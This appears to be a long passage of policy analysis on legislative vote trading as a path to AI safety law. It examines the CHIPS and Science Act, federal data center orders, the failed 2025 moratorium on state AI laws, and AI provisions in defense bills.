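Battaglini and colleagues also found that members more involved in trading were more likely to win a leadership post, a seat on a powerful committee or higher office, but were no better at getting their own bills through Congress. Trading might still help pass a safety provision, because the score they used is based on the bills a member sponsors and can miss a measure that becomes law inside someone else's bill.

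*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson 2020) compared the text of bills with the text of enacted laws to count "hitchhikers", bills that became law as provisions of other bills. More Senate bills became law as provisions of House bills than by passing on their own. Counting hitchhikers also made lawmaking look more productive and less partisan, with success less concentrated among senior members. Counting only stand-alone AI laws will therefore underestimate what Congress has done about AI.

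The count depends on how much text must match before one bill is treated as containing another. It also can't show how many hitchhikers were part of a trade.

Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, studied how leaders seeking to pass laws of general interest added local projects for individual members whose votes they needed. On the highway bills of 1987 and 1991, Evans found that House members who received projects were more likely to side with the bill's managers on important votes. She also examined the deals President Clinton made with members to pass the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993.

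It's hard to know whether a project won a member's vote, because leaders can also give projects to members who would have voted with them anyway. Still, this evidence is fairly encouraging for safety advocates. A member with no interest in AI may want a bridge, and giving him one doesn't weaken the safety provision. Congress stopped funding such projects, known as earmarks, in 2011 and brought them back in 2021.

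### Whether trading leads to better results

Researchers who study real legislatures can't say whether trades do more good than harm, because they don't know what each result is worth to the people it affects. For this reason, Cohen and Malloy say that the overall effect of the trades they found is unclear.

In a laboratory, researchers can set those values themselves. In *Vote trading*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) ran 90 bargaining experiments with groups of three or five people, partly to test Riker and Brams's claim that trading can leave everyone worse off. They concluded that this does happen among real people, according to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017).

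Casella and Palfrey tested their theory, which predicts where vote trading will stop, on 85 university students in committees of five. Each student could see what two or three proposals were worth to every member, and could offer a vote on one proposal for a vote on another. When someone accepted an offer, the screen showed how the trade would change the results, and the students then backed out of about a third of the trades. When time ran out, the computer cast all the votes according to the holders' preferences, and the students earned money for the results they wanted.

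Trading ended at a stable point, where no pair could gain from another trade, in 76 percent of rounds with two proposals and 64 percent of rounds with three. Random trading also reaches stable points fairly often, but the students came closer to them. The theory was worse at predicting individual trades. Many trades changed no result and only gave students extra votes on proposals they cared about, perhaps as insurance.

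Based on the students' payoffs, the five committee members in one version with three proposals would earn a total of 153 points if nobody traded. If they made the trades the theory predicts, all three proposals would pass and the total would fall to 125. Two members would gain and three would lose, one of them dropping from 28 points to zero. In the other two versions, the predicted trades would lead back to the same result as no trading. Casella and Palfrey designed the experiment to test stability, so it isn't a representative sample of all possible trades, but it shows that a committee can trade its way to a stable result that leaves most of its members worse off.

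In *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014) let people in two opposing groups buy and sell votes for money. When the group leaders arranged the trades, the results were better than with no trading, although the minority still won too rarely. In an open market, the minority won too often, and trading could leave people worse off overall. Casella and Macé are more hopeful about systems that let people move their own votes from one issue to another without a trading partner.

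Broken promises and slow results matter a great deal for AI safety, but the laboratory committees faced neither. The students' trades took effect at once, and their proposals paid out right after the vote. Finding out whether a trade produced a good safety law would require following the law for years, which none of these studies did.

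## Chip subsidies and their conditions in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022, so we now have four years of evidence about what each side of a large package received. The act supplied $52.7 billion for semiconductors, created a tax credit for companies that build chip factories, and authorized a large increase in federal spending on science. The Commerce Department had awarded most of the factory money by January 2025, but the science agencies still have not received their increase.

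### How chips and science ended up in one bill

The defense bill for fiscal 2021 authorized the Commerce Department to help companies build chip factories in the United States, but according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), agencies could take only preliminary steps until the 2022 act funded the program. Chipmakers wanted the grants because building and running a factory costs more in the United States than in East Asia, where governments subsidize the industry. Members of Congress who worried about China, or about weapons that depend on foreign chips, also wanted them. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, put the American share of world chipmaking capacity at about 10 percent in 2020, down from 36 percent in 1990.

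The science money had different backers. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted to expand the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. The House Science Committee had its own plans for the research agencies.

Each chamber put chips and science into a huge bill about competition with China. The Senate passed its version, the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), by 68 to 32 in June 2021. The House passed the America COMPETES Act by 222 to 210 in February 2022, with one Republican in favor. Both bills included about $52 billion for chips, but they differed on much of the rest, and negotiators failed to merge them after months of talks.

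In July 2022 Senate leaders gave up on the full merger and built a smaller bill around the chip money. They dropped tariff relief for importers, aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, easier immigration for scientists with advanced degrees, government screening of American investment in China, and $45 billion that the House wanted for supply chains. They considered passing the chip money alone, then added the science part once enough Republicans would accept it. They put the text into a House bill that had originally funded Congress's own operations.

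### McConnell's threat and the votes of July 2022

At the same time, Democrats were trying to pass a separate budget bill through reconciliation, without Republican votes. Bloomberg Tax's *McConnell Threatens China Bill Over Biden Tax, Climate Plan* (2022) lists the bill's main provisions as lower drug prices, higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy, and energy and climate measures. The Senate was split 50 to 50, so Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who had already rejected a larger version.

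On June 30 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said there would be "no bipartisan USICA" while Democrats pursued the budget bill, as Axios' *McConnell threatens to kill China competition bill* (2022) reported. He was offering Republican votes on chips if Democrats dropped the separate budget bill. He had leverage because Bernie Sanders opposed the chip grants as corporate welfare, and without Sanders, Democrats needed at least 11 Republicans to end debate.

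But carrying out the threat would also have hurt Republicans. Intel had warned that it might scale back its planned factories in Ohio if the bill failed, according to National Review. Roll Call's *McConnell threatens support for China bill, citing budget talks* (2022) pointed out that blocking a bill meant to ease shortages could weaken the party's campaign message on inflation. Two business lobbies, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the chip money and opposed the budget bill, according to The Hill's *McConnell ultimatum endangers China competition bill*.

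On July 14 Manchin told Schumer that he would not support the climate and tax measures for the time being. Republicans thought the budget bill was unlikely to pass, and McConnell let the chip bill proceed. Manchin and Schumer quietly resumed their talks within days.

The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on July 27 by 64 to 33. McConnell and 16 other Republicans voted yes, and Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote no. A few hours later, Schumer and Manchin announced a deal on the budget bill, which became the Inflation Reduction Act. Schumer had made Manchin a separate promise about energy permits.

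House Republican leaders then urged their members to oppose the chip bill. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the Science Committee, had helped write the science part but voted no because of the budget deal. The House still passed the bill on July 28, 243 to 187, with one member voting present. It would have passed 219 to 211 even if all 24 Republicans who voted yes had voted no.

Democrats had never promised to give up the budget bill. McConnell had relied on Manchin's refusal, which Manchin was free to reverse. After the Senate vote, Republicans had nothing left to withhold. McConnell could have held out until September 30, when the Democrats' authority to use reconciliation for that bill ran out, but he would have had to resist the chipmakers and much of his own party for two more months. A senator who holds up a subsidy to win an AI testing duty would face similar pressure,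 probably with fewer allies.

### Limits on China and share buybacks

Congress attached conditions to the chip money. For ten years, a company that takes a grant may not materially expand its advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department's 2023 rule treats an increase of more than about 5 percent in a plant's capacity as material, with looser limits for older kinds of chip. A company must notify the department of a planned expansion, and if it goes ahead with one that breaks the rule, the department can take back the whole grant. The tax credit has a similar ten-year condition, which the tax authorities enforce. Applicants also had to certify that they would obey American export controls.

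The limit on share buybacks is weaker. The law bars companies from spending grant money on buybacks or dividends, but a company that had planned to put $1 billion of its own cash into a factory can build with the grant and spend the cash on buybacks. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap by asking applicants about their buyback plans for the next five years and favoring those that promised to refrain from buybacks.

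Commerce also pays the grants in stages, reimbursing companies as they finish agreed parts of a project. The prospect of further payments gives companies a reason to keep to the agreement.

The act imposed no safety requirements on AI developers. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to support technical standards for safe and trustworthy AI, and it let NIST build testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack. This extended work that Congress had assigned in the 2021 defense law, which led to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, which is voluntary for companies. The 2022 act provided $39 billion for chip factories but no money for the AI work. Congress later funded an AI Safety Institute at NIST through its 2024 spending law, which allowed up to $10 million.

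### What Congress authorized and what it paid

Congress appropriated the chip money for several years ahead in the act itself. It only authorized the science funding, so the research agencies had to request that money every year. The table shows the difference in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Chip factories, appropriated | Chip research, appropriated | NSF, authorized | NSF, appropriated |
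|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19.0 | 5.0 | – | – |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

The two chip columns add up to $50 billion. The remaining $2.7 billion went to defense research, cooperation with allies, and training. Over the four years from 2023, the NSF received about $25 billion less than the act authorized, and its 2026 budget was smaller than its 2023 budget. Other agencies also received less than authorized. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* reports that combined 2024 funding for the NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's science office was more than $8 billion short of the $26.8 billion authorized.

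*The road ahead for the CHIPS and Science Act*, from the optics society SPIE, warned that earlier authorizations of large increases had not fared well. In 2023 Congress capped most annual spending as part of a debt-limit deal, which left appropriators little room for new commitments.

It is harder to say whether supporters of science funding made a bad deal. The NSF's budget might have been even lower without the act, and many of them wanted the chip grants anyway, so they gave up little by voting for the package. But the act protected the chip grants much better than the science funding. Advocates who trade for a new AI safety office should therefore try to get several years of appropriations in the same law.

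### Renegotiation and the government's stake in Intel

By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but public records showed no final awards for them as of June 2026. The department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the act passed, and some companies postponed factories while they waited.

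Congress expanded the package's benefits for chip companies after 2022. In 2024 it exempted some of the factories from federal environmental review. President Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the act, but Congress kept it and that summer raised the tax credit from 25 to 35 percent of a company's investment. The credit covers only projects that begin construction before the end of 2026.

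The administration targeted the individual awards instead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that a grant should cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. Samsung's grant covered nearly 13 percent. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the American memory maker Micron brought their grants' shares below 4 percent by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cut or canceled.

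Intel's deal changed the most. Commerce had awarded the company about $7.9 billion for factories in November 2024, and Intel also had a contract worth about $3 billion to make secure chips for the military. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel's shares in return for $8.9 billion that it had promised but not yet paid. It would pay $5.7 billion of this from the factory award as soon as practicable, and Intel would no longer have to meet the award's construction milestones. Intel announced that the government would also give up its rights to recover the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in profits from it.

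Taxpayers may profit from the shares, and a company short of cash may build more if it gets the money early. The government can also buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. But the milestones were the main way to ensure that Intel built what it had promised, and officials bargained them away without a vote in Congress. The ten-year limit on expansion in China is probably safer because Congress wrote it into the statute.

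### Federal land in return for security and testing

AI developers need electricity and permission to build, which the government can help them get. In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers (Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025).

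In return, a company would have to meet government standards for protecting its facilities and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The company would also sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate models from the site for national security and other serious risks. It would report its investors, secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and pay all the costs, including a market rent.

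The order is the closest the federal government has come to trading support for AI computing against a safety provision, but the provision was modest. It required companies to cooperate with evaluations but did not stop them from releasing models that did badly in them. It also applied only to companies that chose federal land, so a developer with a private site could avoid all of its terms. The order did little to make federal sites quicker to build on.

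The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, criticized the order on those grounds and proposed a bigger exchange. The government would set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of several nuclear plants. It would speed up permits, help finance power plants and prioritize turbine orders. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against the most capable foreign hackers, with help from the intelligence agencies. IFP also wanted to let companies use natural gas, because a clean power requirement made the government's offer less attractive.

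IFP's case depends on two claims. The first is that companies underinvest in security because a firm that spends heavily on it may fall behind its rivals, so a requirement that covers all the leading firms would remove much of the disadvantage. The second is that companies care far more about getting electricity quickly than about its price. IFP estimated that one advanced AI chip cost about $11,250 a year, with its purchase and data center costs spread over four years, while its electricity cost about $550 a year. On those figures, leaving the chip idle for a month wastes about $940, more than a year of electricity costs. Faster permits could therefore be worth a lot to a company, and the government could ask for a lot in return.

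The proposal covers theft and sabotage much better than it covers dangerous behavior by the models. A developer could train a model in a perfectly guarded data center and still barely test it. Speeding up construction may also add to the risks that worry safety advocates, so they would have to decide whether better security was worth the extra computing power.

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order. The replacement order, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), kept the offer of federal land and added faster environmental reviews and a plan for loans, grants and tax incentives. It has no requirement to protect model weights or cooperate with testing. Agencies can still put security terms in a lease, but the order doesn't require them to.

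The conditions in Executive Order 14141 lasted just over six months. Biden imposed them by executive order, so Trump could drop them the same way and keep the support. If Congress had written the exchange of support for conditions into law, Trump would have needed Congress to change it.

### Data center bills in 2026

Some members of Congress tried to reverse the order of the exchange by blocking data centers first and asking for safety laws afterward. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring the government to review and approve AI products before release. Those laws would also have to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, give communities a say over new projects, and explicitly end the halt.

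If the bill passed, AI companies would need a safety law before they could build. This would greatly weaken their bargaining position, because they can now keep building without one. But Sanders would first need a majority for the halt, and members willing to support something so drastic would presumably vote for a testing requirement directly. The long list of demands also makes a deal harder, because a company willing to accept testing might still refuse a ban on subsidies. For now, the bill is mostly a statement of what Sanders would ask for.

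Other bills offered the industry help without requiring safety measures. A House bill from Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, would limit lawsuits against data center permits (Davidson, 2026, *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*). The House Judiciary Committee postponed the markup at the last minute in March 2026 (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*).

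Congress did enact one large exchange, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, and limits some lawsuits against them. It passed the Senate on November 19 and the House on December 1, by 249 to 176 with 46 Democrats in favor, according to Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. Trump signed it on December 3. Although the act's text is mostly about energy, Blum describes it as very much a data center bill because a power shortage is the biggest obstacle to building data centers.

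The law's main condition for data centers protects other people from higher electricity bills. Large computing customers must pay the transmission costs regulators assign to them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 90 days to propose rules for sharing grid costs, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Neither account mentions any requirement to test AI models or protect them from theft.

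Voters probably explain much of the difference. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. In September the House had voted 417 to 3 to pass a separate bill that would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, according to Hale's *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (2026). Members can easily explain a lower power bill to voters, but few voters will notice when a company protects its model weights better.

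The new law also leaves safety advocates with less to trade. IFP thought faster access to energy was the most valuable thing the government could offer AI companies, and Congress has now provided part of it. The government can still offer money, federal land and priority for scarce equipment, but a company that can already get its permits faster has less reason to accept strict security or testing terms in return.

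## Broadband money and the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. They needed no Democratic votes to pass a reconciliation bill, and few Republicans wanted to oppose its tax cuts. The bill passed the House by a single vote with the moratorium in it. Forty days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

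### From the House text to the broadband program

The first draft of the ban, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), is dated May 11. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." A state could still have passed a law requiring developers to test their models, but it couldn't have enforced it. The ban would have reached well beyond chatbots, because "automated decision systems" included any process based on AI, statistics or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws, such as those against fraud, that treated AI like any other technology that did the same job. The House later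 added an exception for criminal laws, according to a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025).

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, as DLA Piper records, without a separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have been enough to defeat the bill.

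In the Senate, the moratorium's backers had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which allows a non-budget provision if it is a necessary term or condition of federal spending. The House text included $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department, but according to Lawfare, it was implausible that a national ban on state AI laws was a necessary condition of that spending.

Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handled the moratorium in the Senate, tied it to federal grants to the states. His June 5 text used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress had given $42.45 billion in 2021 to bring fast internet service to places without it. Cruz proposed to add $500 million and make the moratorium a condition of the grants, so he could present it as something states agreed to when they accepted federal money.

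Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian accepted the moratorium on June 21. Axios (2025) reported that parts of the section now had a small budget effect on paper. Cruz had also set aside $25 million to negotiate bulk purchasing contracts for AI infrastructure, which helped the provision survive the review. The new text described the moratorium as a "temporary pause."

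### How much money a state would have risked

On June 25, Cruz's committee said the pause applied only to states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text still held $42 billion "hostage" (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

*The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, traced the disagreement to two clauses. One allowed new grants only to states that complied with the moratorium. The other let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that did not comply, without specifying which funds. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and then enforced an AI law could therefore lose its entire broadband grant. If a state declined the new money but the department withdrew its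 old grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get that grant back.

The parliamentarian then reopened her review. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reports that she would allow the provision only if its conditions were limited to the new $500 million. Cruz's June 27 text therefore protected any state that took none of the new money. But Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI moratorium* that a state that took some of it would still risk all its broadband funding. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ruling.

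| Text | Length | States bound | Broadband money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | None |
| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Those receiving BEAD grants | Up to $42.45 billion in total |
| Senate, June 27 | 10 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | All of their BEAD grants, on Bullock's reading |
| Blackburn and Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | All of their BEAD grants, on Bullock's reading |

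On Bullock's reading, the revised offer was a poor one. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used the example of Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million. If the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, Utah would have received about $3.7 million. Let q be the chance that Utah took the money, broke the moratorium, perhaps by accident, and lost everything. Accepting would pay only if

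3.7(1 − q) > 317q

which means that q had to be below about 1.2 percent, even if Utah placed no value on its own AI laws.

Cruz satisfied the Byrd rule by turning a national ban into a condition on broadband money, which states could decline. The states most interested in regulating AI, such as California and New York, could do without the money and would probably have declined it and kept regulating.

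Cantwell didn't think states could refuse the new money and still use their original grants. They still needed the Commerce Department's approval to spend those grants on broadband networks, and she argued that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could withhold it until they took the new money too. Cruz's office said she was "still wrong," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

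### The argument about conflicting state rules

The moratorium's supporters had a serious complaint about developers having to follow many different state laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily make a different one for each state. It may have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so California's legislature, for example, could set the rule for people who can't vote in California. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also harder for a small company, which has less revenue to cover its legal bills.

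Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025), "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later made the constitutional argument against such a patchwork in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and Thierer wanted Congress to stop any state's AI rules from reaching beyond its borders.

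This is a good argument against fifty different rules on how developers build and test a model. It is much weaker against rules on how landlords use software to set rents, which the moratorium would also have covered, because Denver's rule can differ from Dallas's without much trouble.

It is also an argument for a federal rule, which the bill didn't contain. Lutnick said the bill created "a single national standard for AI," but it only stopped states from enforcing their own rules. After June 27, it might not even have made the rules uniform, because states that declined the money could have kept their laws.

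Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology advisers, also supported it. Within the AI industry, however, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed a ten-year ban.

### Who opposed the moratorium, and what they were defending

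The moratorium was so broad that it threatened laws that had little to do with one another, and the coalition against it was just as mixed. To defend their states' power to legislate, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders on June 27 to remove it. PBS reported that Sanders praised the rest of the bill. Her praise made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium without seeming to oppose Trump.

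State attorneys general also wanted to protect cases they had already filed, including a suit in which dozens of states accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. Cantwell counted 40 attorneys general against the moratorium, while Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who opposed it, counted 37. Child safety groups had helped pass many of the state laws in question. Parents whose children had died after online harm wrote to lawmakers. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who was suing a chatbot company over her son's death.

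Musicians had a stake in the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that protects artists against AI imitations of their voices. Unions wanted states to be free to regulate automation at work. Cantwell also complained that the definition of an automated decision system was so broad that it could block state laws against robocalls, such as one Arkansas passed in 1981. Almost any voter would understand that complaint.

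AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, had less existing law to defend and mainly wanted to keep new laws possible. Legislators in New York and California were considering safety duties for frontier AI developers, and Congress was not close to passing any. Because AI changes quickly, a ten-year moratorium might have outlasted the period when such duties could do the most good.

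Tying the ban to broadband money drew still more opponents. Groups warned that states could lose the full $42 billion, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that Cruz's answer to the Byrd rule had "backfired." Rural states, many of which have Republican senators, had much to lose from a dispute over broadband grants.

### The agreement between Blackburn and Cruz

Blackburn planned to offer an amendment removing the moratorium, but she also wanted Trump's bill to pass. In the last week of June she privately proposed a compromise to Cruz, according to Axios. The moratorium would last two years and exempt all existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits, and laws on children's online safety.

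On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban, and she dropped her amendment. Five years was closer to the two years she had wanted than to his ten. But she had given up the exemption for existing laws, which would have protected the ELVIS Act because Tennessee had already passed it.

Instead, the agreement she got, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, exempted "generally applicable" laws and listed examples: laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To be exempt, however, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

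That night Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, explained why the condition probably left the exceptions with no effect. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which makes the burden disproportionate more or less by design. A law requiring chatbots to give suicidal users a hotline number would have the same problem. Arnold and Bullock considered whether the condition might apply only to the last item on the list, court-made common law, but a comma before the condition suggested that it covered every item. They also thought this new condition might extend the ban to some general laws that earlier drafts had spared, such as data protection laws.

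Companies could probably have used the test in court. Cantwell said that states would have to prove their laws weren't too burdensome, although the text didn't specify who had to prove it. Arnold and Bullock argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) that an AI company could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law, or raise the moratorium as a defense if the state sued first. They saw this as a second Byrd rule problem, since a company's right to sue is hardly a necessary condition of a grant to a state. The parliamentarian apparently never ruled on that point.

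Supporters thought the critics were reading the condition too harshly. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said the agreement simply named some of the general laws that the moratorium already exempted. Judges might well have sided with the states, because courts are reluctant to read an exception so narrowly that it covers nothing. And if Cruz was right about the funding, Tennessee could have kept the ELVIS Act just by declining the new money. But a state that won after three years in court would have spent most of a five-year moratorium unsure whether it could enforce its law.

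### Why Blackburn withdrew

The two senators released their text late on Sunday for a vote expected on Monday or early Tuesday. Democrats on the Commerce Committee had asked Cruz to hold a markup of his June 5 text, but he hadn't done so. Members might have found such problems earlier in a markup.

By Monday, more than 130 organizations had told senators that the exceptions didn't work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the language "without our input." Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the moratorium could still apply to the ELVIS Act.

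This was a serious problem for Blackburn because she had justified the deal by saying that it protected children and artists. If advocates for those groups said it didn't, she would be blamed for the moratorium without getting credit for the exceptions. She withdrew on Monday evening, about a day after the deal. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," according to Tech Policy Press.

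Blackburn returned to her plan to remove the provision, now with Cantwell as a cosponsor. The Senate's vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes at the end of debate on a reconciliation bill, made this possible. Senators could vote against the moratorium and then vote for the tax cuts, whereas House members had to accept or reject the whole package.

Just after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the agreement "terrific" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on "outside interests" and, without naming Blackburn, reminded senators that "your word is your currency." He then withdrew the compromise and suggested a voice vote on removing the moratorium, since many colleagues would rather not vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

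The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's provision, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) lists Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted to keep it. Later that day, Tillis and two other Republicans voted against the whole bill, which passed 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote. The House passed the Senate's version 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

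The lopsided vote greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz still wanted a moratorium, and many Republicans presumably saw no point in defending one that was about to lose. The count before the deal collapsed is a better guide. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Three had publicly opposed the moratorium by June 25: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. With Blackburn against Cruz, one more Republican vote would have been enough to remove the moratorium.

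### What the deal offered, and to whom

Cruz offered money to the states and exceptions to Blackburn, but AI safety advocates would have received nothing. The bill created no federal duty to test AI systems, disclose information or report incidents, and its list of exceptions didn't mention state laws that imposed such duties. Better wording might have satisfied the child safety groups and the artists, and the AI safety groups would then have lost their most persuasive allies.

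The deal didn't offer Blackburn much either. Tennessee would keep all its laws if the moratorium failed, so the compromise could only help her if she thought one might pass anyway. Suppose she rated the harm from a ten-year ban at 10 points, and from a five-year ban with working exceptions at 2. If she thought the ten-year ban had a 40 percent chance of surviving without a deal, the expected harm from refusing would be 4 points, and she should take the compromise. But if the exceptions didn't work, the five-year ban would be about half as harmful as the ten-year ban, or 5 points, and she should refuse. Arnold and Bullock's reading could therefore have changed her decision even if her estimate of the votes stayed the same.

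Zweifel-Keegan wrote a year later, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, that breaking the agreement had seriously chilled Blackburn's relations with Cruz. But she lost less than a senator who breaks a promise after getting her half of a trade, because nothing had passed yet.

Opponents could refuse a deal because states could keep passing AI laws without one. As states did so, the industry would be worse off without a deal, so it should have been willing to offer more the next time. Blackburn had already set her terms in her July 1 statement, saying that Congress should first pass a federal privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill placing duties on online platforms used by minors. She later built her own package around that idea.

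But the industry's allies could also pursue preemption without making those concessions. House Republican leaders tried to put it into the annual defense bill that November. In December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money, an estimated $21 billion according to Lawfare, from states with AI laws that his administration considered "onerous." The order revived Cruz's broadband condition without the exceptions Blackburn had negotiated, although Trump excluded state child safety laws from the preemption he asked Congress to pass.

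## AI provisions in the annual defense bills for 2026 and 2027

Congress writes a defense bill every year, so a provision that negotiators drop one December can come back the next. Senate leaders cut government screening of American investment in China out of the chip package in 2022, and Congress enacted a version of it in the defense bill for fiscal 2026. Negotiators left out two AI provisions that supporters had hoped to include in that bill: preemption of state AI laws, and the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. A year later, they reportedly put three other bills on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China into the final text for fiscal 2027.

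### Preemption and the GAIN AI Act in late 2025

In mid-November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering putting preemption into the defense bill. Trump soon called for the same thing. Unlike the reconciliation bill that had carried the moratorium, the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and most Democrats wouldn't accept preemption without strong federal rules to replace the state laws.

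House leaders never published text for the preemption provision, so wavering members couldn't tell what federal rules, if any, would come with it. Most of the opponents had helped defeat the moratorium that summer. Thirty-six attorneys general and about 280 state legislators wrote to Congress. Josh Hawley and the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also objected. On December 2, Scalise said leaders would look for another place to put the provision.

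The GAIN AI Act had got much further. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had it added to the Senate's version of the defense bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The act would have required companies selling advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern to certify beforehand that they had offered the chips to American buyers first.

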